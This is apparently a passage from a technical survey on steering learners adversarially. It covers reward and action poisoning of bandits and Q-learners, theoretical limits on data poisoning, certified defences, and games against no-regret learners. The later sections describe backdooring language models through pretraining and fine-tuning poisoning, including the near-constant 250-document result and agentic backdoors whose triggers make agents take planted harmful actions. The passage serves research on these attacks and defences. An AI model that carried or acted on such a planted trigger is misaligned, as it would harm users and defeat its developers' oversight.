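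| Learner | Cost that is enough | Cost that is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | √(log T), up to log log T factors | √(log T) |
| ε-greedy with exploration falling as 1/t | log T | log T |
| Any learner with regret of order T^α, if the target's loss stays below the maximum | T^α | T^α |
| Any learner with regret of order T^α, whatever the losses | T^((1+α)/2) | T^α |

The table leaves out constants and the number of options. In the last row, nobody has closed the gap between the sufficient cost and the necessary cost, which are T^0.75 and T^0.5 when α = 1/2.

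Low regret does not protect a learner from this kind of steering. Suppose one option always has a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 1 − 1/√T. A learner that chooses the worse option in all T rounds has a total regret of √T, which is within Exp3's guarantee. Ma and Zhou also attacked ExpRb, a learner designed to keep its regret low when someone tampers with its losses by up to a stated amount. In the easier of their two tests, ExpRb chose the target 98.3% of the time when set to allow for tampering of up to T^0.5, and 63.2% of the time when set to allow for up to T^0.9.

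### Changing actions instead of rewards

Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, study an optimizer that cannot change the rewards but can replace the learner's choice with another option. The learner receives the substitute's reward but attributes it to the option it originally chose. Liu and Lai measure the attack by the number of replacements.

Suppose three options pay 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 on average, and the target is the one that pays 0.3. Whenever the learner chooses the best option, the optimizer replaces that choice with the worst option. The learner's estimate for the best option then falls to about 0.1, below its estimate for the target. Liu and Lai's optimizer has to identify the worst option first, but it still steers a UCB learner with only about log T swaps over T rounds.

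The method fails if the target is the option with a reward of 0.1. The optimizer can only pass on rewards from the existing options, and none has a lower reward than the target, so it can make the others look as bad as the target but no worse. A UCB learner divides its choices among options that look equal, and the optimizer would have to keep swapping for as long as the learner did so.

Liu and Lai's theorem for this case is weaker than that argument suggests. With about log T swaps, no optimizer can make a UCB learner choose the worst option more than T − O(T^α) times, where α is now any number below 9/(64K). With two options, α is at most about 0.07, so when T is a million, T^α is less than 3. The theorem therefore rules out near-perfect control only when T is extremely large.

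They also designed a learner that resists swapping if it is given an upper limit on the number of swaps. It first tries each option twice as many times as that limit, then allows for the largest error the swaps could have caused. In a simulation with ten options and ten million rounds, up to 2,000 swaps left its performance almost unchanged. Raising the limit protects against more swaps but increases the learner's regret proportionally.

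### Four levels of control over a learner with many states

In a bandit problem the learner can try any option at any time, but a Q-learner may first have to reach a state where the action is available. The usual model of such tasks is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. The rewards and probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy assigns an action to every state. The process often restarts after a fixed number of steps, and each run is called an episode.

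*The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (Zhang, Bharti and colleagues, 2021) works out how many steps the best optimizer needs to bring a Q-learner to a target policy. The paper's "teaching dimension" is the expected number of steps for the hardest combination of process, target and initial values. The learner is ε-greedy, but when it explores, it never picks the action it currently values most. The optimizer sees all the learner's values and can give rewards of any size. The paper considers four levels of optimizer, which differ in what else the optimizer controls.

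| Level | What the optimizer controls | Teaching dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewards, states and the learner's actions | S |
| 2 | Rewards and states | S(A − 1) |
| 3 | Rewards, and which of the possible next states occurs | of order SAH × (1/(1 − ε))^D |
| 4 | Rewards only | of order SAH × (1/(p(1 − ε)))^D |

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the length of an episode. D is the length of the shortest path to the hardest-to-reach state, and p is the smallest probability of any possible transition. The first two results are exact. For the other two, the upper and lower bounds nearly match.

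At level 1 the optimizer visits each state once, makes the learner take the target action and gives a reward large enough to make the learner rank that action first. With 20 states and 4 actions, this takes 20 steps. At level 2 the learner chooses its own actions, and in the worst case it ranks the target action last. The optimizer then has to punish each of the three other actions before the learner prefers the target, so it needs 60 steps. Random exploration doesn't change the average number of steps in this worst case. The learner may try the target action early by luck, but it may also waste a visit on an action that the optimizer has already punished.

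From level 3 onward, the optimizer must lead the learner to each state by a route the process allows. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues prove the exponential lower bound with a process they call the peacock. Its neck is a row of D states, and its tail is a fan of states beyond the neck. In each neck state, one action can lead forward, and every other action sends the learner to a dead end, where it stays until the episode ends. The learner initially ranks the target action in each tail state last, so it must visit that state A − 1 times on average. Each visit requires another trip along the whole neck.

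Suppose the neck has 10 states, the tail has 20, there are 3 actions and an episode lasts 20 steps. The learner has to reach the tail 40 times, which takes 800 steps with no exploration. Even if the learner already prefers the forward action everywhere on the neck, it explores with probability ε at each step, and one exploratory action ends the attempt. With ε = 0.1, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35%, so the optimizer needs about 2,300 steps. With ε = 0.5, it needs about 819,000. A level 4 optimizer must also wait for the forward moves to succeed by chance. For D = 10, p = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the exponential factor in the table rises from 2.9 at level 3 to about 2,900 at level 4.

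The matching upper bound comes from a procedure that handles one state at a time. The optimizer uses rewards to teach the learner a route to the state, then to teach it the target action there. It orders the states so that no later route passes through a finished state.

Exploration helps a learner that is learning on its own, but a Q-learner that never explores is the quickest to teach at levels 3 and 4. These results assume that one reward can move an action to the top or bottom of the ranking. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues leave open what happens if rewards must lie between 0 and 1. They also let the optimizer stop the learning as soon as the learner has the target policy, so the optimizer never has to keep the learner on that policy.

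### Limits on the size of each change

The thresholds on Δ, the largest change the optimizer may make to any reward, come from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper on adaptive attacks. The learner in that paper never stops learning, and the proofs start from a bound on how far its values can drift.

If the optimizer added Δ to every reward, each value would rise by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which equals Δ/(1 − γ). In the long run, no other sequence of permitted changes can push a value further. The best action's value can therefore fall by at most Δ/(1 − γ), and a rival's can rise by at most the same amount. The best action stays ahead if its lead is more than 2Δ/(1 − γ), which is true whenever Δ is below

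Δ₁ = (1 − γ) × gap / 2

The gap here is the smallest lead that the best action has over the second-best in any state. Below Δ₁, the learner ends up with its own optimal policy whatever the optimizer does, so this is an impossibility result. It suggests defending the learner by designing rewards that give the best action a large lead. A related threshold, Δ₂, uses the largest lead over a target action in any state. Below Δ₂, the learner cannot settle on the target policy, though it may not settle on its own optimal policy either.

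There is also a threshold above which the optimizer can always enforce the target:

Δ₃ = (1 + γ) × gap / 2

This gap is the largest lead that the optimizer has to overcome. The attack constructed in the proof raises the value of every target action by Δ/(1 + γ) and lowers the values of the alternatives by the same amount, which closes any lead smaller than 2Δ/(1 + γ). To hold a value at its new level, the optimizer has to change the reward by Δ/(1 + γ), plus up to γΔ/(1 + γ) to offset the change in the value of the next state, for a total of at most Δ.

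For a single state with a gap of 1, the thresholds are as follows.

| Discount factor γ | Target impossible below | Target enforceable above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.995 |

The thresholds are equal only at γ = 0, and at γ = 0.9 they leave every value between 0.05 and 0.95 undecided. The guarantee against steering almost disappears as γ approaches 1, but this doesn't prove that learners who care about the future are easy to steer.

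When there is only one state, both actions lead back to it, so future rewards add the same amount to the value of each. An optimizer can therefore make the target action the better one at any γ by adding slightly more than 0.5 to each of its rewards and subtracting the same amount from each of the other action's rewards. This direct calculation leaves only the values from 0.05 to 0.5 undecided.

Experiments also show that the upper threshold is not tight. Zhang and colleagues used a row of five states in which every move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal at one end gives a reward of 1. The optimizer's goal was to make the learner walk into the wall whenever it was at the other end. Δ₁ and Δ₂ are both 0.0069 and Δ₃ is 0.132, but every attack they tried also worked at Δ = 0.1. Their learner had a constant learning rate of 0.9, while the theorems require a rate that shrinks over time,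 so the experiments don't test the theorems exactly.

### Watching the learner's progress

The attack behind Δ₃ is non-adaptive. It sets a new reward for each action in each state and then waits for the learner to find them. An ε-greedy learner may need a number of steps exponential in the number of states to find them all, so Zhang and colleagues get an exponential upper bound on how long the attack takes. They state in their abstract that non-adaptive attacks require exponential time, but they prove only this upper bound.

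An adaptive optimizer can use rewards to lead the learner to chosen states. Zhang and colleagues' Fast Adaptive Attack begins with the target state furthest from the start. It makes moves towards that state look attractive, teaches the target action when the learner arrives, and then moves on to the next target state without disturbing the actions already taught. On a grid, this takes time at most of order e^k × S² × A, where k is the number of states with a target action. The bound is polynomial in the number of states if k grows no faster than log S. The result also requires that Δ never restricts the attack, which in the five-state example means a Δ of about 1, far above Δ₃.

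This result is consistent with the peacock example, where even an optimizer that watches every step needs exponential time. The bound for the adaptive attack includes the expected time to travel between the two states that are furthest apart. That time is modest on a grid but exponential in the peacock example, because one wrong move wastes the whole episode.

In the five-state row, the learner spent about 30 steps off target on average under the adaptive attack at Δ = 1, compared with about 9,430 under the non-adaptive attack at Δ = 0.2. Part of that difference comes from the larger reward changes allowed at Δ = 1. At Δ = 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones. In a fairer comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave all the attacks the same limit of 2 and lengthened the row from 3 to 12 states. The time off target grew roughly exponentially with the number of states for the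 best non-adaptive attack they found, and in proportion to it for the adaptive attacks.

### Removing the limit on each change

An optimizer that can change each reward by any amount can make any policy optimal in a broad class of processes. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) proves this for learners that maximize their average reward over an unlimited time, provided that every policy keeps returning to every state. The optimizer knows the process but doesn't need to know the learning algorithm.

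How much the rewards must change depends on how much better the learner could do by departing from the target policy in a single state. Checking these single departures is enough. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 30 of them, compared with more than a million alternative policies. For each departure, Rakhsha and colleagues take the gain in average reward, add a safety margin, and divide by the share of time the learner would spend in that state. The result is how far the optimizer would have to lower that action's reward if it changed nothing else.

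If the changes to rewards are measured by the largest single change, the optimizer needs at most the largest of these amounts. It needs at least half that amount multiplied by an overlap coefficient. The coefficient is 1 if the next state has the same probabilities whatever the learner does and wherever it is. It is 0 if two choices have no possible next state in common, and the lower bound is then 0 too. In the one-state example with a gap of 1, the coefficient is 1, so the bounds are 0.5 and 1, ignoring the margin. The true minimum is 0.5, because the optimizer can raise one reward and lower the other by 0.5 each.

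That split is a poor choice against a learner that is still learning, because the optimizer would have to change the reward every time the learner took the target action. Rakhsha and colleagues' optimizer therefore leaves the target action's rewards alone and lowers only those of other actions. The total change to the rewards is then at most proportional to the learner's regret, plus a constant. As in Ma and Zhou's attack, steering a learner with a better regret guarantee takes less change.

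Changing where actions lead is less reliable than changing rewards. If every action in every state gives the same reward, no change to the transitions can make one policy better than another. In a four-state simulation, Rakhsha and colleagues could always enforce the target policy by changing rewards, but could not do so by changing transitions once the required margin exceeded 0.85.

Even unlimited changes to rewards can fail to steer a learner that can represent only certain patterns of value. Suppose a learner scores three options by multiplying a single weight by 1, 2 and 3. A positive weight makes the third option best and a negative weight makes the first one best, so no rewards can make the second option the sole favourite. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) characterizes which target policies can be attacked successfully in linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transition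 probabilities are linear functions of a list of features. An attack counts as successful only if the changed rewards make the target policy optimal at every stage and in every state the learner can reach.

### Rewards that must stay between 0 and 1

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an optimizer cannot steer the learner to some target policies when every reward must stay between 0 and 1. Their optimizer may change a reward only when the learner departs from the target policy. They impose this rule because a successfully steered learner follows the target policy nearly all the time, so changing the rewards it collects there would usually require an amount of change proportional to T.

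Their counterexample has two states, two actions and episodes of two steps. At each step, the learner can stay where it is or switch to the other state. Staying gives a reward of 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, and switching always gives 1. The target policy is to stay every time. A learner that starts in the first state and stays twice earns 0.5. If it switches and then stays, the optimizer can cut the reward for switching to 0 but may not change the 0.6 for staying. Switching and then staying therefore earns at least 0.6, so no permitted change can make the target policy optimal.

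The impossibility depends on the rule as well as on the bounds. If every episode starts in the first state, an optimizer that could also cut the 0.6 to 0.4 would succeed, since switching and then staying would earn only 0.4. The total change to the rewards collected would still be small, because a learner that has adopted the target policy never reaches the second state. If many episodes start in the second state, the learner collects that reward regularly, so the optimizer has to keep reducing it.

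Swapping actions also fails in this example. If the optimizer replaces the switch with a stay, the learner earns 0.25 twice, which equals what the target policy earns instead of falling below it. For the same reason, swapping actions can't steer a learner to the worst option in a bandit problem.

Combining the two methods works for every target policy. Whenever the learner departs from the policy, the optimizer carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. The learner ends up where the target action would have taken it, but without the reward, so each departure appears only to reduce its reward. The optimizer needs no knowledge of the process. Against any learner whose regret is of order √T, the total cost is also of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Rangi and colleagues show that this bound can't be improved in general, because for at least one such learner, every attack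 whose cost grows more slowly than √T fails.

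## Theorems and tests on corrupting part of the training data

A teacher with a teaching set supplies everything the learner sees, but someone who plants pages on the web or false ratings in a shop supplies only part of it, and the honest data still move the learner towards the truth. How far the optimizer can steer the learner depends on how much influence each planted example can have and on whether any honest example counteracts it.

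The simplest case is a learner that computes an average. Suppose the honest data average 0 and a planted point can lie at most a distance R from 0. If planted points make up a share ε of all the data, they can move the average by at most εR, which happens when they all lie at distance R on the same side. With R = 10, moving the average by 1 requires planting at least 10% of the data. With no limit on R, a single point could move the average anywhere.

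A learner that takes the median is harder to move. If 10% of the points are planted, they can shift the median at most to the value that 55.6% of the honest data lie below. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, that is a shift of 0.14, and putting the planted points further out does not increase it.

Some results report planted examples as a percentage of the honest examples instead of the whole training set. Ten planted examples added to a hundred honest ones are 10% by the first measure and 9.1% by the second.

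### The malicious-noise limit

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li study a learner that draws labelled examples at random. The optimizer knows the true rule and the learner's internal state, and with probability η it can replace each draw with any example. The learner must find a rule that misclassifies less than a share ε of the honest yes examples and less than a share ε of the honest no examples. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee this once η reaches ε/(1+ε). If ε is 10%, the limit is about 9.1%, or one planted example for every ten honest ones.

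The proof uses two rules. Rule 1 labels item u yes and item w no, and rule 2 does the reverse. Both label a third item, v, yes. Suppose ε = 10% and the learner receives 1,100 examples labeled yes.

| Item | If rule 1 is true | If rule 2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| v | 900 honest | 900 honest |
| u | 100 honest | 100 planted |
| w | 100 planted | 100 honest |

The learner receives the same data in both cases, and the optimizer can make the no examples match in the same way. Any definite answer about u is wrong under one of the rules, and that mistake alone misclassifies 10% of the honest yes examples or 10% of the honest no examples. More data and computing power don't help. Answering at random on u and w would lower the learner's expected error to 5% in either case, so the exact limit applies to learners that must commit to an answer.

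Kearns and Li also showed that the limit is roughly right. For a finite class of rules, a learner that searches for the rule with the fewest disagreements with a large sample succeeds whenever η is below ε/4, though the search may be very slow. Learning takes many more examples close to the limit. If η is Δ below it, the learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d is the VC dimension, according to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*. With ε = 0.1 and d = 10, that is about 2,000 examples at Δ = 0.01 and 110,000 at Δ = 0.001, ignoring constant factors.

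The limit exists because the optimizer chooses the errors. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) recounts that if labels flip at random, many efficient algorithms can reach any accuracy at any error rate below one half. A learner tolerates far fewer chosen errors if it sees only yes examples. For rules that require some of n features to be present or absent, Kearns and Li showed that the limit for such a learner is below ε/(n − 1), where ε is the permitted error. With 101 features and a permitted error of 10%, the learner cannot tolerate one planted example in a thousand.

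These impossibility results for the learner concern the worst case, in which the rules and the mix of honest data favor the optimizer. The optimizer's success is also modest, because it keeps the learner from the truth but doesn't choose what the learner ends up with.

### Which models planted data can produce

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask whether planted data can bring a learner to one particular set of weights. Every training example pulls the weights in some direction, and training can settle only where the average pull is zero. A target is reachable if some set of planted examples cancels the pull of the honest data there:

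(1 − λ) g(honest) + λ g(planted) = 0

Here λ is the planted share and g is the average gradient, which measures the pull, at the target weights.

The threshold τ is a ratio of planted to honest examples below which no planted data can achieve this. Calculating τ requires no training because the target is given in advance. One pass over the honest data measures how strongly they pull the model away from the target, and the formula for the training loss gives the strongest opposing pull a planted example could have.

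In logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no classification, the limit arises because examples that the target model gets wrong can pull its weights towards zero with unlimited force, while each example it gets right pushes them outwards with a force of at most about 0.28, measured along the weights. A harmful target gets many honest examples wrong, so the honest data pull it inwards and the planted data must push it back out. If the honest pull averages 0.14, τ is 0.5, and the optimizer needs at least one planted example for every two honest ones.

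Two targets with the same error rate can have very different thresholds. Suppose every honest example has a single feature with the value 1 and the label yes. A learner with any negative weight gets all of them wrong, but the target weight −1 has a τ of 2.6 and −0.1 has a τ of 0.19. Reaching −0.1 at that ratio takes planted examples with a feature value of about 12.8 and the label no. If feature values must stay between −1 and 1, the ratio needed rises to 1.1.

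Least-squares regression has no threshold when planted values are unlimited, for the same reason that one distant point can move an average anywhere. For linear classifiers with two classes, the threshold τ is exact if the optimizer can plant any data. For neural networks, Lu and colleagues proved only that a target is unreachable when the ratio is below the threshold, so a ratio above it does not guarantee success.

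They tested ratios above and below the threshold τ. On a toy data set, the planted examples they found lowered accuracy from 100% to 0% only when the ratio was at least τ. For images, they first damaged a trained model by changing its weights, then tried to reproduce the damaged model with planted data. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Learner and images | τ | Weights changed directly | Planted data at ratio τ | Planted data at ratio 0.03 |
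|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 1.15 | 70.9 | 69.7 | 23.0 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 0.98 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 9.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.29 | 21.7 | 20.0 | 13.7 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 1.08 | 24.8 | 22.8 | 13.2 |

When the ratio of planted to honest images was at τ, here roughly 1, the planted images did nearly as much damage as changing the weights directly. When Lu and colleagues kept the ratio at 1 but chose target weights for digit recognition with a τ above 1, the search never found planted images whose gradient cancelled that of the honest ones.

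The last column shows that τ is not a safety margin. A ratio of 3% is far below every threshold in the table, yet it lowered the learners' accuracy by between 10 and 23 points. Training with those planted sets produced bad models other than the exact target. Ruling out a given loss of accuracy would require showing that every model that bad is unreachable. The values of τ in the table are also estimates. Lu and colleagues calculated them with the two-class formula because it predicted the results better. The threshold they proved for many classes is about 4 times lower for the first three rows and 11 times lower for the last.

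### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, relate how much corrupted data a learner can tolerate to how many examples it needs to learn. Suppose the most efficient learner needs n honest examples to classify a particular input correctly. They conjecture that with a training set of N examples, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of N/n added or removed examples. The intuition is that if N/n of the examples are false, a random draw of n will contain one of them on average.

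They prove this for several tasks. In one, the learner has to memorize the labels of m unrelated items, so it needs on the order of m random examples to be likely to have seen any given item. With 1,000 items and 100,000 examples, each item appears about 100 times. If an optimizer adds 100 copies of one item with a false label, the learner sees about as many false labels as true ones for that item, though the added copies equal just 0.1% of the honest data.

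The general argument resembles Kearns and Li's. Suppose two possible worlds produce data that differ in a share δ of examples. A learner then needs at least about 1/δ examples to tell the worlds apart, and an optimizer can make one world's data look like the other's by changing that share.

But 1/δ is only a minimum, and noisy tasks can need far more. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, a learner needs about 4,100 flips to tell with 90% reliability which side it favours. For a million flips, N/n is therefore about 240, but heads leads by about 20,000, so an optimizer would have to add about 20,000 tails to defeat a simple count. The mismatch grows as the coin gets closer to fair, so a constant factor can't correct it. The conjecture is more plausible where honest labels are nearly always right.

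It also applies to only one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) objects that it overestimates attacks on overall accuracy, because different inputs may need different planted examples. In the memorization task, for example, spoiling one item takes 100 planted examples, but spoiling 100 items, a tenth of the total, takes 10,000. That is one planted example for every ten honest ones, which is exactly Kearns and Li's limit for an error of 10%.

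### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a particular result. Steinhardt and colleagues' certificate covered the overall error rate, while Deep Partition Aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2021) covers individual predictions. It sorts the training examples into k groups by a fixed rule, trains a separate model on each group, and combines their predictions by vote.

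Adding or removing one example affects one group and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 700 of 1,000 models label a picture a cat and 200 label it a dog. Each changed vote can narrow the 500-vote lead by at most two, so the answer is still cat after any 249 additions or removals. This holds whatever the planted examples look like.

The defence reduces accuracy because each model learns from only N/k examples. On handwritten digits, Lu and colleagues found that splitting the data among 3,000 models lowered a convolutional network's accuracy from 99% to 93% before any attack. If a model needs n examples to be accurate, there can be only about N/n groups, so the number of changes the defence tolerates is also of order N/n. Where the lethal dose conjecture holds, no other defence can improve on this number by more than a constant factor, and the way to tolerate more changes is to find learners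 that need less data. Wang and colleagues did this by automatically varying the training images, which let them use more groups at the same accuracy. This roughly doubled the number of tolerated changes for CIFAR-10, a set of images of everyday objects, and more than tripled it for images of traffic signs.

A certificate protects only the predictions with a large enough lead. Lu and colleagues tested the defence with logistic regression, 3,000 groups and a planted ratio of 0.8%. It certified 49% of the test images and reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.3 points to 4.2.

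### A near-constant number of documents

*Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* reported that planting 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough for three of four attacks to survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Even that small share is a lot of text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments), it is 260 million.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the corrupted share of the training data matters. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on amounts of text proportional to their size. The planted documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough to teach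 this, but 250 were enough at every size, even though they made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

The pattern was the same when they fine-tuned an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success rate for a given number of planted examples. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally.

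A better-chosen set of 100 documents might still succeed. Anthropic says the study's result concerns simple triggers for low-stakes behaviour. The result held across the sizes tested, but no theorem establishes it. To guarantee an answer against 250 planted documents, a vote among separately trained models would need a lead of more than 500 votes, and therefore more than 500 language models.

### Why a narrow trigger is cheap

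In the memorization task, spoiling an item takes as many planted examples as there are honest examples of that item. Honest text contains no examples of a made-up trigger phrase, so adding more of it makes the planted documents a smaller share of the whole but doesn't contradict them. There is therefore little reason for the number of planted documents needed to grow. This doesn't explain why it takes 250 documents instead of one. Souly and colleagues suggest that a network needs a certain number of successive updates on planted data to learn the behaviour.

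The bounds on overall accuracy still hold. In Kearns and Li's worst case, a planted share of 0.00016% can prevent a learner from guaranteeing an error below about 0.00016% on ordinary inputs. If the trigger appears in a smaller share of ordinary inputs than that, the model can fail on all of them and stay within the bound, because overall accuracy is an average over inputs and the optimizer has picked ones too rare to affect it much.

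*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) works this out exactly for a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. To first order in the planted share π, the attack leaves accuracy on clean inputs unchanged. If the neuron's features are fixed, the trigger's strength has to grow as π^(−1/2), so planting a hundredth as many examples takes a trigger 10 times as strong. If the features can adapt, as they do in modern networks, the strength grows as π^(−1/4), and the same reduction takes a trigger only about 3 times as strong. For a trigger of fixed strength, both formulas still require a fixed share of the training data. The model helps to explain why narrow triggers can work with few planted examples, but it doesn't show that a constant number is enough however large the training set.

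Broad damage does depend on the share of the training data that is corrupted. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share. They also proved that this power is generically 2 in a smooth model near its optimum, so a tenth of the corruption would do a hundredth of the damage. The powers they measured were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare examples that contain much of what there is to learn.

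### How constant the number is

Later experiments also found that the number of planted examples matters more than their share, but the number needed differed. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs that fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on data containing planted examples meant to teach it to misuse its software tools. No run with fewer than 750 planted examples succeeded, even when there was so little clean data that 750 would have been 49% of the total. Success became common from about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold across these runs, a much narrower range than in the 2025 study.

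*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that the minimum number of planted examples needed to teach a model a behavior depends on how the training is set up. The planted examples taught a model with 8 billion parameters to answer one named user in German. With 100,000 clean examples and a batch size of 128, 500 planted examples were enough and 400 were not. The minimum appears to change with the batch size. When the total number of examples was fixed, raising the planted share first increased the rate of German answers and then reduced it, so some clean data helped the optimizer. With 500 planted examples, adding clean data weakened the effect once the average batch contained less than one planted example. With 1,500, each run's highest rate of German answers stayed between 42% and 62% for every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 examples.

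Souly and colleagues had left open whether a behaviour planted in pretraining would survive a developer's later training on clean data. In their own tests, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted, and then used only clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer. They counted the attack as successful on a test prompt if the agent took the planted harmful action at least once in 32 attempts. With the more effective of two triggers, the attack succeeded on 13% of test prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. At every size, the poisoned model's general ability was within one point of a clean model's, and the agent almost never took the harmful action without the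 trigger.

All three model sizes were trained on the same amount of text, so this experiment shows that larger models are easier to steer when the corrupted share is fixed, but it provides little evidence about whether the number of corrupted documents needed is constant. At the lowest share tested, 0.0005%, the largest model still took the planted action on some prompts. That share is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 tokens in the 2025 study's 250 documents.

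## Theorems on playing against a learner that has its own goals

The owner of an online marketplace may face sellers whose software learns what prices to charge. The owner can influence this software only through its own decisions, such as which products to promote, and cannot rewrite the software's records or forge its profits. Each decision also affects the owner's income. Game theorists model this as a repeated game of T rounds. In every round the optimizer (here, the owner) and the learner (the software) each choose an action and receive a payoff that depends on both choices.

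### The Stackelberg value

The standard benchmark for the optimizer's earnings is the Stackelberg value. It is the most the optimizer can earn per round by committing to a fixed strategy, possibly a randomized one, when the learner knows that strategy and plays its best response. If several responses are equally good for the learner, it is assumed to pick the one the optimizer prefers.

In the following game, the optimizer chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. The first number in each cell is the optimizer's payoff and the second is the learner's.

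| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The learner earns 1 for matching the row and 0 otherwise. Row 2 gives the optimizer more than row 1 in either column, but if the optimizer always plays row 2, the learner plays column 2 and the optimizer earns 1. If the optimizer plays each row half the time, the learner averages 0.5 from either column. Assuming the learner breaks this tie in the optimizer's favour, it plays column 1 and the optimizer averages 1.5. Playing row 2 more often would make the learner switch to column 2, and playing it less often would reduce what the optimizer earns from column 1, so the Stackelberg value is 1.5.

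### What the optimizer can always secure

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that an optimizer can get as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, meaning one whose average regret per round falls to zero. They assume that the learner has no action for which some mix of its other actions always does at least as well.

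The optimizer only has to move slightly away from the tie. In the game above, it can play row 2 with probability 0.49 each round. Column 1 then gives the learner 0.51 on average and column 2 gives 0.49, so each choice of column 2 adds 0.02 to the learner's regret. If the learner's regret averages 0.001 per round, it can choose column 2 in at most 5% of rounds, and the optimizer earns at least 1.42 per round. To do this, the optimizer needs to know the learner's payoffs but not its learning algorithm.

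In a constant-sum game, where every gain for one player is an equal loss for the other, Deng and colleagues showed that the optimizer cannot do better than this in the long run. The learner's total falls short of what it could secure against a perfect opponent by at most its regret, which therefore caps the optimizer's extra gain. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) shows that an optimizer that knows the update rule can force about as much regret as the theory allows. Against a common family of learners with step size η, it can force regret of at least order 1/η or ηT, whichever is larger, over T rounds. The learner does best with η near 1/√T, but the optimizer can still gain about √T. Over a million rounds, that is on the order of 1,000, or 0.001 per round.

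### Exploiting a learner that follows past averages

Outside constant-sum games, some no-regret learners can lose much more. Deng and colleagues prove this with a game in which the learner has three actions. Here 0.1 replaces the small positive number in their version.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer aims to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, which gives it a payoff of 2, but no fixed strategy achieves this profitably. If the optimizer plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, which gives the optimizer −2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff is at most 0 whichever column the learner plays. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

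Now suppose the learner always chooses the action that would have earned it the most so far. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The table shows what each action would have earned the learner if played from the start.

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | What the learner plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | The game ends |

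The optimizer earns nothing in the first 550 rounds and 2 in each of the last 450, for a total of 900, or an average of 0.9 per round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 0. Replacing 0.1 with a smaller number brings the average closer to 1.

The learner is responding to an average that no longer describes the optimizer's play. By round 800 it has seen 500 Tops and 300 Bottoms, and Right is the best response to that mix. But the optimizer is now playing only Bottom, and the best response to Bottom is Mid. The learner still ends the game with no regret, because it earned 0 in total and no single action played in every round would have earned more.

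The same plan works against every mean-based learner, meaning one that almost never plays an action whose total past payoff is well below the best action's. Some versions of Exp3, which Ma and Zhou attacked through its losses, are mean-based. So are some versions of multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm that raises an action's probability exponentially with its past payoffs. These algorithms move from Left to Right gradually, but the delay takes up a share of the rounds that shrinks to zero as T grows.

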